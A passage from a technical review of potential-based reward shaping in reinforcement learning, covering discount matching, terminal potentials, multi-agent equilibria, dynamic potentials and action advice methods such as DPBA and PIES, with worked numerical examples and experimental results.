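Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential Φ = b/(γ − 1), because then γΦ − Φ = b. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, the potential is −10 in every state.

In a continuing task, the constant adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's return and changes nothing. In an episode of N steps, it adds only

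b(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

which depends on N. A positive b therefore favours longer episodes, and a negative b favours shorter ones.

In the stay-or-exit task with γ = 0.9, exiting gives a reward of 5 and staying gives 0. Adding 1 to every reward makes staying for ever worth 10 and exiting at once worth 6, so the agent stays. The opposite error occurs if exiting gives −5 and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Staying for ever is then worth −10 and exiting at once is worth −6, so the agent accepts a penalty of 5 to end the episode.

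Setting the terminal potential to zero fixes both cases by changing the last shaping reward from b to b/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving b forever. When b = 1, exiting earns 5 + 10 = 15, compared with 10 for staying. When b = −1, the bad exit earns −5 − 10 = −15, compared with −10 for staying. In each case, the better choice earns 5 more than the other, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

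Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, shifted rewards by a constant to make agents more or less adventurous. They stated that adding b to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it raises every action value by b/(1 − γ). Müller and Kudenko corrected this argument by adding the missing condition on terminal states. The optimal policy can change if the same shift also applies to the step that ends an episode.

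The problem would not show up in Sun and colleagues' demonstration grid, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. They found that a negative shift made learning faster. A negative shift favours short episodes, and the shortest route to the goal was already the best policy. A positive shift b is riskier in such a task. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever is worth 100b and the last step to the goal is worth 1 + b, so any b above about 0.01 makes wandering forever better than reaching the goal.

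A constant shift of the potential affects episodes that end at a terminal state differently from those that end at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that adding c to the potential of every non-terminal state makes each episode that terminates lose c, while one that reaches the time limit after T steps loses c(1 − γ^T). With their settings, the difference is only about 0.04c. At γ = 1, the episode that times out would lose nothing, and the difference would be the full c.

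Müller and Kudenko's experiments show that a constant shift in the potential can cause trouble even when the designer follows their rule about truncation. In one grid world, each step gave a reward of −1, γ was 0.95, and the time limit was 250 steps. When the initial action values are zero, their method offsets the step reward by lowering every non-terminal potential by 20. Any step that ends an episode then has a shaping reward 20 higher than it would without the shift, even if the episode ends only because time has run out. In some runs, the agent got stuck moving back and forth into a non-goal square where an earlier episode had timed out. Müller and Kudenko expect longer episodes to help, since the agent would be more likely to find the goal before timing out. Bootstrapping at timeouts and keeping the ordinary potential there would avoid the extra 20.

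### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that matched shaping preserves all the Nash equilibria and adds no new ones in games where the agents' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. Each agent i can have a private potential Φ_i. In state s, shaping lowers agent i's value for every combination of actions by the same Φ_i(s), so the agent has no new reason to change its policy, whatever the others do. Lu and colleagues also prove necessity, meaning that shaping rewards of any other form may change the equilibria in some game. Devlin and Kudenko independently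 proved sufficiency for a potential that all the agents share.

Lu and colleagues define the potential of terminal states as zero but don't explain why. Grześ shows the reason with a two-step game for two agents. On the first step, the first agent's choice alone determines whether both agents go to x₂ or x₃. From x₃, they always continue to x₆, where each gets 9. From x₂, they reach x₄ and get 10 each if they choose the same action, or reach x₅ and get −10 each if they choose different ones.

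Some equilibria of the game lead to x₄ and others lead to x₆. Those that lead to x₆ require the other agent to be unpredictable in x₂, since otherwise the first agent could go to x₂ and match its action. No equilibrium leads to x₅, because the first agent could avoid the loss by choosing x₃ at the start.

If x₅ has a large potential M, every other state has a potential of 0, and x₅ keeps its potential when the game stops, then each agent gets −10 + γM in x₅. For γ = 0.9 and M = 30, that is 17, more than either could get anywhere else. Choosing different actions in x₂ is now an equilibrium, although it gives each agent −10 in the real game. Neither of the old equilibria still holds. An agent heading for x₄ would gain by switching its action, and the first agent can now expect at least 13.5 in x₂ whatever the second one does, which is better than the 9 in x₆.

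The discounts match throughout, and both agents have the same potential. If play continued in x₅ forever, later shaping rewards would cancel the 27 that each agent received on arrival. Because the game ends there, x₅ is worth −10 again only if its potential is zero.

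## What a matched discount leaves open: the course of learning

With matched discounts and a terminal potential of zero, shaping does not change the optimal policies. This guarantee concerns the full discounted return, but an agent in training learns only from single rewards or sums over a few steps, and it acts on value estimates that are still wrong. Two potentials that both satisfy the theorem can therefore lead to very different training runs.

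*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes taking potentials from a language model, describes the theorem as covering the end point of learning, not its speed. The paper argues that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by drawing the agent away from useful states, but it doesn't measure this effect because its pilot ran without shaping.

Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, measured how the size of the shaping reward affects learning. He based the potential on the straight-line distance to the goal and multiplied the shaping reward by factors from 0.1 to 10,000. There was no discounting, so every factor kept the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a corridor of 64 places, where the potential was close to V∗, large factors sped up learning and never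 hurt. In a maze with walls, a factor of 2 worked best and larger ones slowed learning. In a bigger maze, following the straight line led the agent into dead ends, and with a factor of 10,000 it did not reach the goal in a reasonable time.

### Potentials as starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed exactly what a fixed potential does to a simple learner. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it adds αδ to the entry for the action taken, where α is the learning rate and

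δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives matched shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with each table entry higher by Φ(s). He proved by induction that their tables always change by the same amounts.

At the start, neither table has changed. Suppose that all changes so far have been equal, so the second table still exceeds the first by Φ(s) in every state. Writing Q for the first table, the second learner's next error is

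r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

As in the proof from the Bellman equation, Φ(s′) can move outside the maximum. The result is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the shaped learner's error. Both tables therefore change by the same amount again.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and r = 0, with potentials of 2 in s and 5 in s′. A shaped learner whose table starts at 0 has an error of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and so does an unshaped learner whose entries start at 2 and 5.

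The proof requires a fixed potential, the same learning rate and the same sequence of experiences. The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions based only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including the one that takes the action with the highest Q-value except for an occasional random one. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to similar methods.

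With a shaping discount of 1, the error in the example would be 3 instead of 2.5, and the extra 0.5 would be added every time the agent made that transition. No starting table can reproduce this, because learning gradually overwrites the starting values, while the residual reward continues throughout training.

For a learner that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values to the potential. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state, so shaping may still be useful there. The choice of potential matters in both cases. He cites earlier work on tasks with a goal, where an agent whose estimates start too low may need exponentially long to reach the goal even once. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high avoid this problem.

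Even the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a 25-by-25 grid, where the best actions then have a shaped reward of exactly 0 and all others a negative one. When the Q-table started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action disappoints, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. At −1, a poor action can look good merely because the agent has tried it. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a while to settle, and a value very close to 0 worked best. (They print that value as 0.01, but their argument calls for one slightly below zero.)

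### Why standing still can look profitable

Matched shaping is the sum of the progress part, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). An agent that stands still receives only the per-step term, which is a penalty where the potential is positive and a reward where it is negative. Over the full discounted return, however, neither favours standing still.

A designer who bases the potential on distance can choose either sign, counting up towards the goal from zero or counting down from zero at the goal. Grzes and Kudenko (2009), in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reported that this choice, the discount and the type of task reward all affect learning. Grześ's thesis has a chapter on the same analysis, from which the following shaping rewards come. They are for a corridor with its goal 16 steps from the start, at γ = 0.9:

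| Between places this many steps from the goal | Positive potential: forward | Positive potential: back | Negative potential: forward | Negative potential: back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 15 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 7 and 6 | 0 | −1.9 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 and 1 | −0.5 | −2.4 | 1.1 | −0.8 |

The positive potential penalises steps towards the goal once the agent gets close, and the negative one rewards steps away from the goal while the agent is far off. Both effects occur when the agent's distance from the point where the potential is zero exceeds γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Grześ also found that a positive potential never penalises progress if it grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with each step towards the goal.

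He tested negative and positive potentials with Sarsa at γ = 0.95, in corridors where each step gave a reward of −1. With 32 places, the agent learned faster with the negative potential. With 40 places, the negative potential worked very well at first, but after about 200 episodes the agent began to wander. In longer corridors it never learned, and individual episodes lasted millions of steps.

Wiewiora's result helps to explain the failure. In the 40-place corridor, the negative potential is equivalent to starting values as low as −39, although no policy can be worth less than −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. When estimates start this low, an action can look attractive just because the agent has already tried it. Grześ's tests fit this explanation. The only reward came at the goal, and Grześ got an agent with a negative potential to reach it by starting the Q-table above zero.

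He also tried leaving γ out of the shaping reward, which has the drawback of introducing the residual reward. Both signs then worked equally well, even in a corridor of 128 places, but the agent still got into loops in the maze with dead ends.

Jeon and colleagues also set γ_s = 1 for their running humanoid, because they found training unstable with the matched formula. They report that training became much faster and more stable, but give no figures for the comparison. The per-step term may not have caused the difference, because with their potentials it is at most 0.06 in size, which is tiny compared with the reward for good running.

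### Logs that rank failure above success

Training programs often record the plain sum of an episode's rewards, without discounting. For matched shaping, the plain sum over N steps is

Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_N)]

If the potentials are negative, the last part grows with the length of the episode.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, an agent that stays at the start until the 324-step limit collects 324 × 0.01 = 3.24 in shaping rewards. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 in shaping rewards and 0.94 from the task, for a total of about 2.04. A designer who judged training by total reward, including shaping, would therefore rate the agent that never moved above the one that reached the goal.

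With discounting, the successful agent correctly ranks above the one that stands still. The successful agent gets 1.78, with 1 from shaping and 0.78 from the task, while the other gets 0.96. Logging the task reward separately avoids the problem.

### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential keeps the guarantee. On steps between non-terminal states, it leaves the progress part unchanged but changes the reward by −(1 − γ)c, so a designer can use the shift to avoid rewarding the agent for standing still. Müller and Kudenko derived how large the shift should be.

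Suppose all estimates start at the same value, Q₀. The first update of an action raises its estimate if R′ + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, which means

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

where R′ is the shaped reward. Ideally, steps to a higher potential pass this test and all other steps fail it, so the agent repeats the right actions from the beginning. If the task gives the same reward r on every ordinary step, their rule amounts to

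c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent then learns as if its table had started at Q₀ + c + Φ(s) = r/(1 − γ) + Φ(s), where r/(1 − γ) is the value of never reaching the goal and Φ(s) is the designer's original potential.

They tested the rule on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.95 and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the shift given by the rule led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. These three successes amount to one confirmation, because Q₀ drops out of the equivalent starting table and the three settings are therefore the same learner apart from chance. The wrong shifts are more informative, because they show how badly a seemingly harmless constant can affect learning. All of these tests used a potential that rises exponentially towards the goal, for the reason Grześ had identified, and that was a perfect guide to the route.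 The rule's weakness is that it can make the last step of an episode far too attractive, as in the runs where the agent went back to a square where time had once run out.

Müller and Kudenko then tested DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Untrained networks gave estimates between about −1 and 1. At γ = 0.99 these move the threshold by at most 0.01, so only the task's step reward matters much. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. The agent solved this task reliably only with no shift or with the shift that raised each reward by 1. That shift gave the best policies, as the rule predicts.

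The evidence from Cart Pole is weaker. The agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, so the rule calls for lowering each reward by 1. Every shift that lowered the rewards worked, but so did using no shift. Shifts that raised the rewards left performance near zero. Raising each reward by 1 requires lowering the potential by 100, and dropping the pole then earns a shaping reward of about 100. Later updates should correct the agent's attraction to dropping the pole, but the agent did not overcome it during training.

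### A pre-registered test in small mazes

Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed their conditions, measures and statistical tests before running their main experiments, which is rare in this literature. They trained PPO agents on two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In one, a wall with a single opening separates the agent from the goal; in the other, the barrier is a line of lava. The grid is 9 by 9, and each episode has a new map. The agent has no memory and sees only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells around it. (The guarantee covers such agents too, because the shaping rewards telescope on every path, whatever the agent can see.)

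They compared no shaping with two potentials in matched form. Both are minus the distance to the goal, but one uses the straight line and the other the shortest path around walls and lava. Including variants, there were 160 runs of 3 million steps, ten for each combination of condition, task and view. The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeds from the start and 0 for one that never does:

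| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010, corrected for the number of comparisons). It also beat no shaping, though only barely with the larger view (p = 0.0499). Unshaped agents rarely died once they had some training. They mostly ran out of time on the near side of the lava because they had not found the opening, which the shortest path goes through.

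On the wall task, unshaped agents already did well, so shaping could help only a little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but its runs varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

Another planned comparison kept the straight-line distance but rewarded increases in potential without deducting anything for decreases. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task, and they went round in loops in almost every test episode. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this for ever gives a discounted return of up to about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, which is more than reaching the goal gives. Shaping with the straight-line potential and a matched discount did not speed up learning, but it prevented this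 failure.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also planned to test whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They compared how many steps successful agents needed after crossing the barrier and detected no difference between the views. The intervals were wide, so a moderate effect remains possible.

### Early deaths in the lava

Shaping also caused more training episodes to end in lava. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential, and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the 5×5 view, the shares were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%, respectively. These figures are exploratory because the registered tests did not cover them, but their direction matches a prediction from the formula.

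Lava is a terminal state, so its potential must be zero. All other potentials are negative, so a step into lava earns a positive shaping reward, −Φ(s). With the straight-line potential, this reward is about 0.5 halfway to the goal, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping total, so the task reward still makes the goal better. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has only the reward for each step to learn from. The straight line to the goal also often crosses the lava, which may explain why that potential caused more deaths.

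Lowering the potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava made no difference to learning, and the death rate was 0.563. The formula may explain why the change gave so little protection. Approaching the lava becomes less attractive, but the final step into it earns 0.118 more because the agent leaves a state with a lower potential.

### Runs that never learned

On the wall task with the 5×5 view, the average for the shortest-path potential is low mostly because the agent never learned in three of the ten runs. Those three agents looped until time ran out in almost every training episode. The other seven ended with success rates between 0.94 and 1.00, and every unshaped agent learned.

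In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal. The per-step term seemed a likely cause, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran ten more agents with 1 added to the potential, which penalized standing still. Timeouts now earned less than successes, but two of the ten agents still never learned. The agents looped about as often as before, and the average area under the success curve was 0.61, slightly below the unshifted 0.65. The shift also weakens the signal at the goal, because the last step now carries a shaping reward of almost −1.

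The ten runs in this exploratory follow-up show that the per-step term is not the whole explanation, but they are too few to show whether the shift had a small effect. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes but tested neither. One is reward normalisation. Their program rescales rewards during training, so shaping can change the scale of the task reward the agent learns from, and the potentials cancel only approximately.

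The other effect comes from the critic. Matched shaping leaves PPO's advantage estimates unchanged only once the critic has learned V − Φ. The potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map. The critic's input doesn't include that position, and a smaller view provides less information for inferring it. An experiment that gave the critic the distance directly would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. It also uses a single set of PPO settings for every condition, so other settings might remove the loops or make them more common.

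## Potentials that depend on actions, time or the learner

So far every potential has been a fixed function of the state. Several extensions of the theory let a designer express that one action is better than another, or use knowledge gained after training has begun. Most of them still add differences in potential to the reward and rely on telescoping, so the discount has to match as before. However, the potential left over at the start of the sum can now depend on the agent's choice or on the time of the visit. One method instead leaves the reward unchanged and uses the designer's advice only when the agent chooses an action.

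### Advice about actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) gave each pair of state and action its own potential, Φ(s, a). In what they called look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next, in s′. The reward therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as on the transition, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) note in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*.

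The discounted sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the agent chooses a₀. Shaping lowers the value of each action by that action's own potential:

Q under R′ = Q under R − Φ(s, a)

An agent can choose between 8 now and 10 three steps later, and at γ = 0.9 the action values are 8 and 7.29. A designer correctly favours the 8 and gives that action a potential of 5 and the other a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 3 and 7.29, so an agent that takes the action with the highest learned value will wrongly wait, even though the designer's advice was good.

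To avoid this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). The totals are then 8 and 7.29 again. The advice still has an effect, because at the start of training the learned values are all 0 and the agent simply follows Φ. Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next, shows what happens after that. Its error with look-ahead advice is

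r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

so the sum Q + Φ changes just as the table of an unshaped learner would if it had started at Φ(s, a). The advice sets the starting preferences, and experience gradually replaces them.

If the discount inside F is γ_s instead of γ, every transition keeps a residual reward of (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′, a′), which adding Φ back doesn't remove. Methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly, also have no obvious place to add Φ back. In these methods, even with an accurate critic, the advantage of the action favoured by Φ would be too low.

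Look-back advice avoids the correction by comparing the present action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s_t, a_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})/γ

The division by γ is needed because the deduction comes one step after the bonus. At γ = 0.9, the agent receives 5 for taking an action with potential 5 and −5.56 on the next step, which discounts to −5. Without the division, it would gain 0.5 every time it took the action. From step t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})/γ, which the agent can no longer influence, so it can choose by its learned values alone.

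The drawback is that the reward now depends on the previous step, which isn't part of the current state. This does no harm while the policy is fixed, because the agent's choice of action in a state s doesn't depend on what it did before reaching s, so the values of all actions in s shift by the same average amount. During learning, however, the policy changes, and the estimates for two actions may come from periods with different average shifts. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, Wiewiora and colleagues provided the theory only for look-ahead advice.

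### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) observed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the existing proofs assumed a potential that never changes. Their own formula gives the potential a time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The potential may change between these times, but the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the potential that state had when the agent arrived.

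Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent moves from A to B and then to a terminal state. A has potential 0, and B has potential 5 when the agent arrives. While the agent is in B, the designer raises B's potential to 8.

| Potential used when the agent leaves B | Shaping reward for reaching B | Shaping reward for leaving B | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one from arrival, 5 | 4.5 | −5 | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
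| The new one, 8 | 4.5 | −8 | 4.5 − 7.2 = −2.7 |

With the new potential, the agent loses 2.7 for passing through B only because the designer raised B's potential. If the designer had lowered it, the agent would have gained. This mistake is easy to make in code, since a function that computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the latest potential will use the new value for both states. To avoid it, the program can store Φ(s′) on each step and subtract the stored value on the next.

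Designers often change a potential to fade the shaping out. If they multiply the whole shaping reward by a weight w that shrinks over time, the agent gains a state's potential at one weight when it enters and loses it at a smaller weight when it leaves. With γ = 0.9, if w drops from 1 to 0 while the agent is in a state with potential 5, the agent keeps the 4.5 it gained on entering. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s), which makes the weight part of the potential. If w shrinks slowly, weighting the whole reward causes only a small error on each step, but the errors add up.

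With correct pairing, the shaping rewards from the start of a run add up to −Φ(s₀, 0), whatever the agent does. The potentials must be bounded over all states and times, and terminal states still need a potential of zero. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to multiple agents, where a changing potential also preserves Nash equilibria.

However, a potential that changes during learning is not equivalent to a set of starting values, because those values cannot include changes the designer makes later. In the earlier example, the potentials were 2 in s and 5 in s′, and both learners had an error of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. If the potential of s′ rises to 6 before the agent arrives, the shaped learner's error becomes 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. The unshaped learner's error is still 2.5, because its table started with 2 and 5.

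For the same reason, a changing potential can disturb learning even when the pairing is right. At any given time, the potential shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, but a table holds estimates from different times. Suppose the agent last tried the action worth 8 when the state's potential was 5, and the action worth 7.29 after the potential had dropped to 0. The table then holds 3 and 7.29, and the agent prefers the worse action until it tries the better one again. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) remark that Devlin and Kudenko mainly studied randomly generated potentials and did not show improved performance. The 2012 result is therefore better evidence that changing potentials are safe than that they improve learning.

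### Stored transitions and a potential that keeps improving

Designers must make another decision about timing when a learner reuses old transitions. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a small vision language model to compare pairs of images of a robot's workspace and pick the one closer to the goal. A second network is trained on these choices, and its output, mapped to between 0 and 0.9, is the potential. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the last step still earns at least 0.1 after the whole potential is subtracted.

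The network keeps learning during training, and after each round the program recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored transitions with the latest potential. Müller and Kudenko justify the changing potential by the 2012 theorem, but that theorem covers a different construction. Here, every stored transition has the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the same potential, so the shaping is static between updates and the static theorem applies. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from updating the potential of s′ but keeping the old one for s, which breaks the cancellation.

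Recomputing everything also has a drawback, because after each update the critic's values still fit the old potential, and the critic has to learn the new shift in every state. Whether it can keep up depends on the learning algorithm, and neither theorem covers this.

### Turning any advice into a potential

Potentials that depend on actions can be awkward to specify. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage one action and sets its potential to 1, with 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, taking that action gives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To make this reward positive, the expert would have to assign higher potentials to whatever the action leads to, which requires knowing how the environment works.

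They wanted the expert to be able to write down a reward directly, such as 1 for each move to the right, and have the program find a potential whose differences reproduce it. Call the expert's reward R†. The program learns Φ(s, a) as a second value function, alongside Q, for the reward −R†. Once Φ has settled for the agent's present policy, it satisfies a Bellman equation:

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

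Rearranging it gives

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

The left side is the average look-ahead shaping reward, so the agent receives the expert's reward on average. This holds only if the program learns Φ with the same γ that it uses in F. Since Φ changes during training, the shaping reward also has to use the timed form, which takes the value of each potential at the time of its own visit.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method, later known as dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the far corner. The expert gave a reward of 1 for each move right or down. When the program added this reward directly, the agent learned to collect it by moving in a loop and got worse over time. With DPBA, it learned the route much faster than an agent without advice. DPBA also did best at balancing a pole on a cart, where the expert rewarded pushing the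 cart in the direction the pole was leaning.

In the pole task, they tuned γ separately for each method. The best values were 0.8 without shaping, 0.4 for DPBA and 0.99 for the three other kinds of shaping, so the agents weren't optimising the same objective. DPBA also performed best when every method used 0.8, so the tuning probably doesn't explain its lead.

### The step that fails

DPBA combines action potentials with changing ones, so the agent should have to add something back when it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues summed the shaping rewards from time 0 and concluded that

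Q under R′ = Q under R − Φ₀(s, a)

where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If the program sets all potentials to 0 at the start, there appears to be nothing to add back, and the agent can choose by its learned values.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The sum does start at time 0 for the first state and action of the run. For a pair that the agent visits later, at time t, the sum of rewards from there starts at t and leaves −Φ_t(s, a). The correct relation is

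Q under R′ = Q under R − Φ_t(s, a)

and the agent has to choose by Q + Φ_t. With a potential that depended only on the state, the slip would have been harmless, since Φ_t(s) is the same for every action. Here it differs between actions, and it is zero only at the start.

In the stay-or-exit task, the agent in state A can stay for a reward of 0 or exit for 5, with γ = 0.9. Suppose a misguided expert gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent stays. As long as the agent stays, Φ(A, stay) settles at −10, and Φ(A, exit) is 0. The shaping reward for each step in A is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which equals the expert's reward. Staying forever is worth 10 and exiting is worth 5, so the agent stays. If it adds Φ_t to these values, they become 0 and 5, and it exits.

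A simpler reason to doubt the original claim is that if the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average, the agent is in effect training on R + R†. DPBA was supposed to replace this naive method, which can't be safe for arbitrary advice. DPBA's better result on the large grid after 100 episodes probably comes from the period before Φ had settled.

The original tests used sensible advice, so they had little chance of exposing the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues first repeated both tasks, with a slightly different version of the pole task, and confirmed that DPBA speeds up learning when the advice is good. They then built a 2 by 2 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.3, and had the expert give a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the corrected agent converged to the shortest route, but the DPBA agent did not, even with more exploration.

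### Why the correction removes the benefit

However, with a good expert on the same small grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the two uses of the potential. When advice is positive, Φ starts at 0 and keeps falling. The agent adds the latest Φ when it chooses an action, but its learned values still reflect earlier, less negative potentials, so the advised actions look worse than they are.

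The problem appears at the first advised move. All entries in both tables are 0, and the expert gives a reward of 1. The shaping reward is γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so Q doesn't change. The potential of the advised action falls to −β, where β is the learning rate for Φ. If β is 0.1, the corrected total for that action is −0.1, while the totals for untried actions are still 0. The agent will therefore avoid the advised action the next time it visits that state.

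More generally, on each step the change in Q moves the corrected total Q + Φ by the same amount as Sarsa would without advice. The change in Φ then pushes the total in the direction of −R†, away from the advice. This push disappears as Φ converges, so the agent still finds the best policy.

### Advice in the choice instead of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues concluded that it is better to leave the reward alone. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task's own reward and learns Φ from −R† as before. It combines them only when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest

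Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since −Φ estimates the value of future rewards from the expert, the agent at first prefers actions that the expert likes. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent chooses actions using only Q, which was learned without any shaping reward.

In state A with the misguided expert, staying scores 10ξ and exiting scores 5, so the agent exits once ξ is below 0.5. If ξ stopped at 0.6, the agent would stay forever. The guarantee therefore depends on the weight ξ reaching zero while the agent still has time to learn, not on telescoping, and it doesn't require a matched discount. The γ in Φ only determines how far ahead the agent counts the expert's rewards, and using a different value there would not affect the final policy.

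On the small grid, PIES found the best route with the bad expert and learned slightly faster than plain Sarsa with the good one. On the larger grid and the pole task, both with good advice, the improvement over Sarsa was clearer. But Behboudian and colleagues set C according to the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one on the small grid. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good risks trusting bad advice for too long or discarding good advice too early. On the larger tasks, they also compared PIES only with the corrected DPBA, which they had already found to be slow, and not with the original. The experiments therefore don't show that PIES learns faster from good advice than the flawed method it replaces.

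### The learner's own values as the potential

An agent whose potential was V∗ could recognise mistakes from the immediate reward, but nobody has V∗ before training. Adamczyk and colleagues use the best available substitute, the agent's current estimate of it. Their potential is

Φ(s) = ηV(s)

where V(s) is the highest entry in the present table for state s, and η (eta) is a scale factor that the designer chooses. The potential needs no knowledge of the task, and it changes whenever the agent learns something.

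The target for an update is the task reward, plus the shaping reward, plus γV(s′). Collecting the terms gives

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s)

With a positive η, the estimate for the next state counts for more than usual, and the agent subtracts part of its estimate for the present state. This could make the estimates feed on themselves and grow without limit. To rule that out, Adamczyk and colleagues require each round of updates to bring any two value tables closer together. A difference between the tables enters through V(s) with weight |η| and through V(s′) with weight γ(1 + η). If the weights add up to less than 1, the difference shrinks. This holds when

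−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

Within this range, the values converge to V∗/(1 + η) and the potential to ηV∗/(1 + η). (The printed theorem omits the η in the potential's limit, but the proof includes it.) In the choice between 8 and 7.29 with η = 0.05, the final action values are 7.62 and 6.91. They still differ by 0.71, so the optimal policy is the same.

The upper limit falls from 0.11 at γ = 0.8 to 0.053 at 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99. At γ = 0.99, which is typical in practice, the theorem therefore covers positive potentials only up to half a per cent of the value estimate.

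A mismatch between the discounts has an unusual effect here, as a short calculation shows. If the shaping reward is γ_sηV(s′) − ηV(s) and learning settles, the agent ends up with the optimal policy for a discount of

(γ + ηγ_s)/(1 + η)

This is a weighted average of the two discounts. With γ = 0.99, γ_s = 1 and η = 2, the average is about 0.997. The agent would look roughly 300 steps ahead instead of 100, even though the designer left γ at 0.99.

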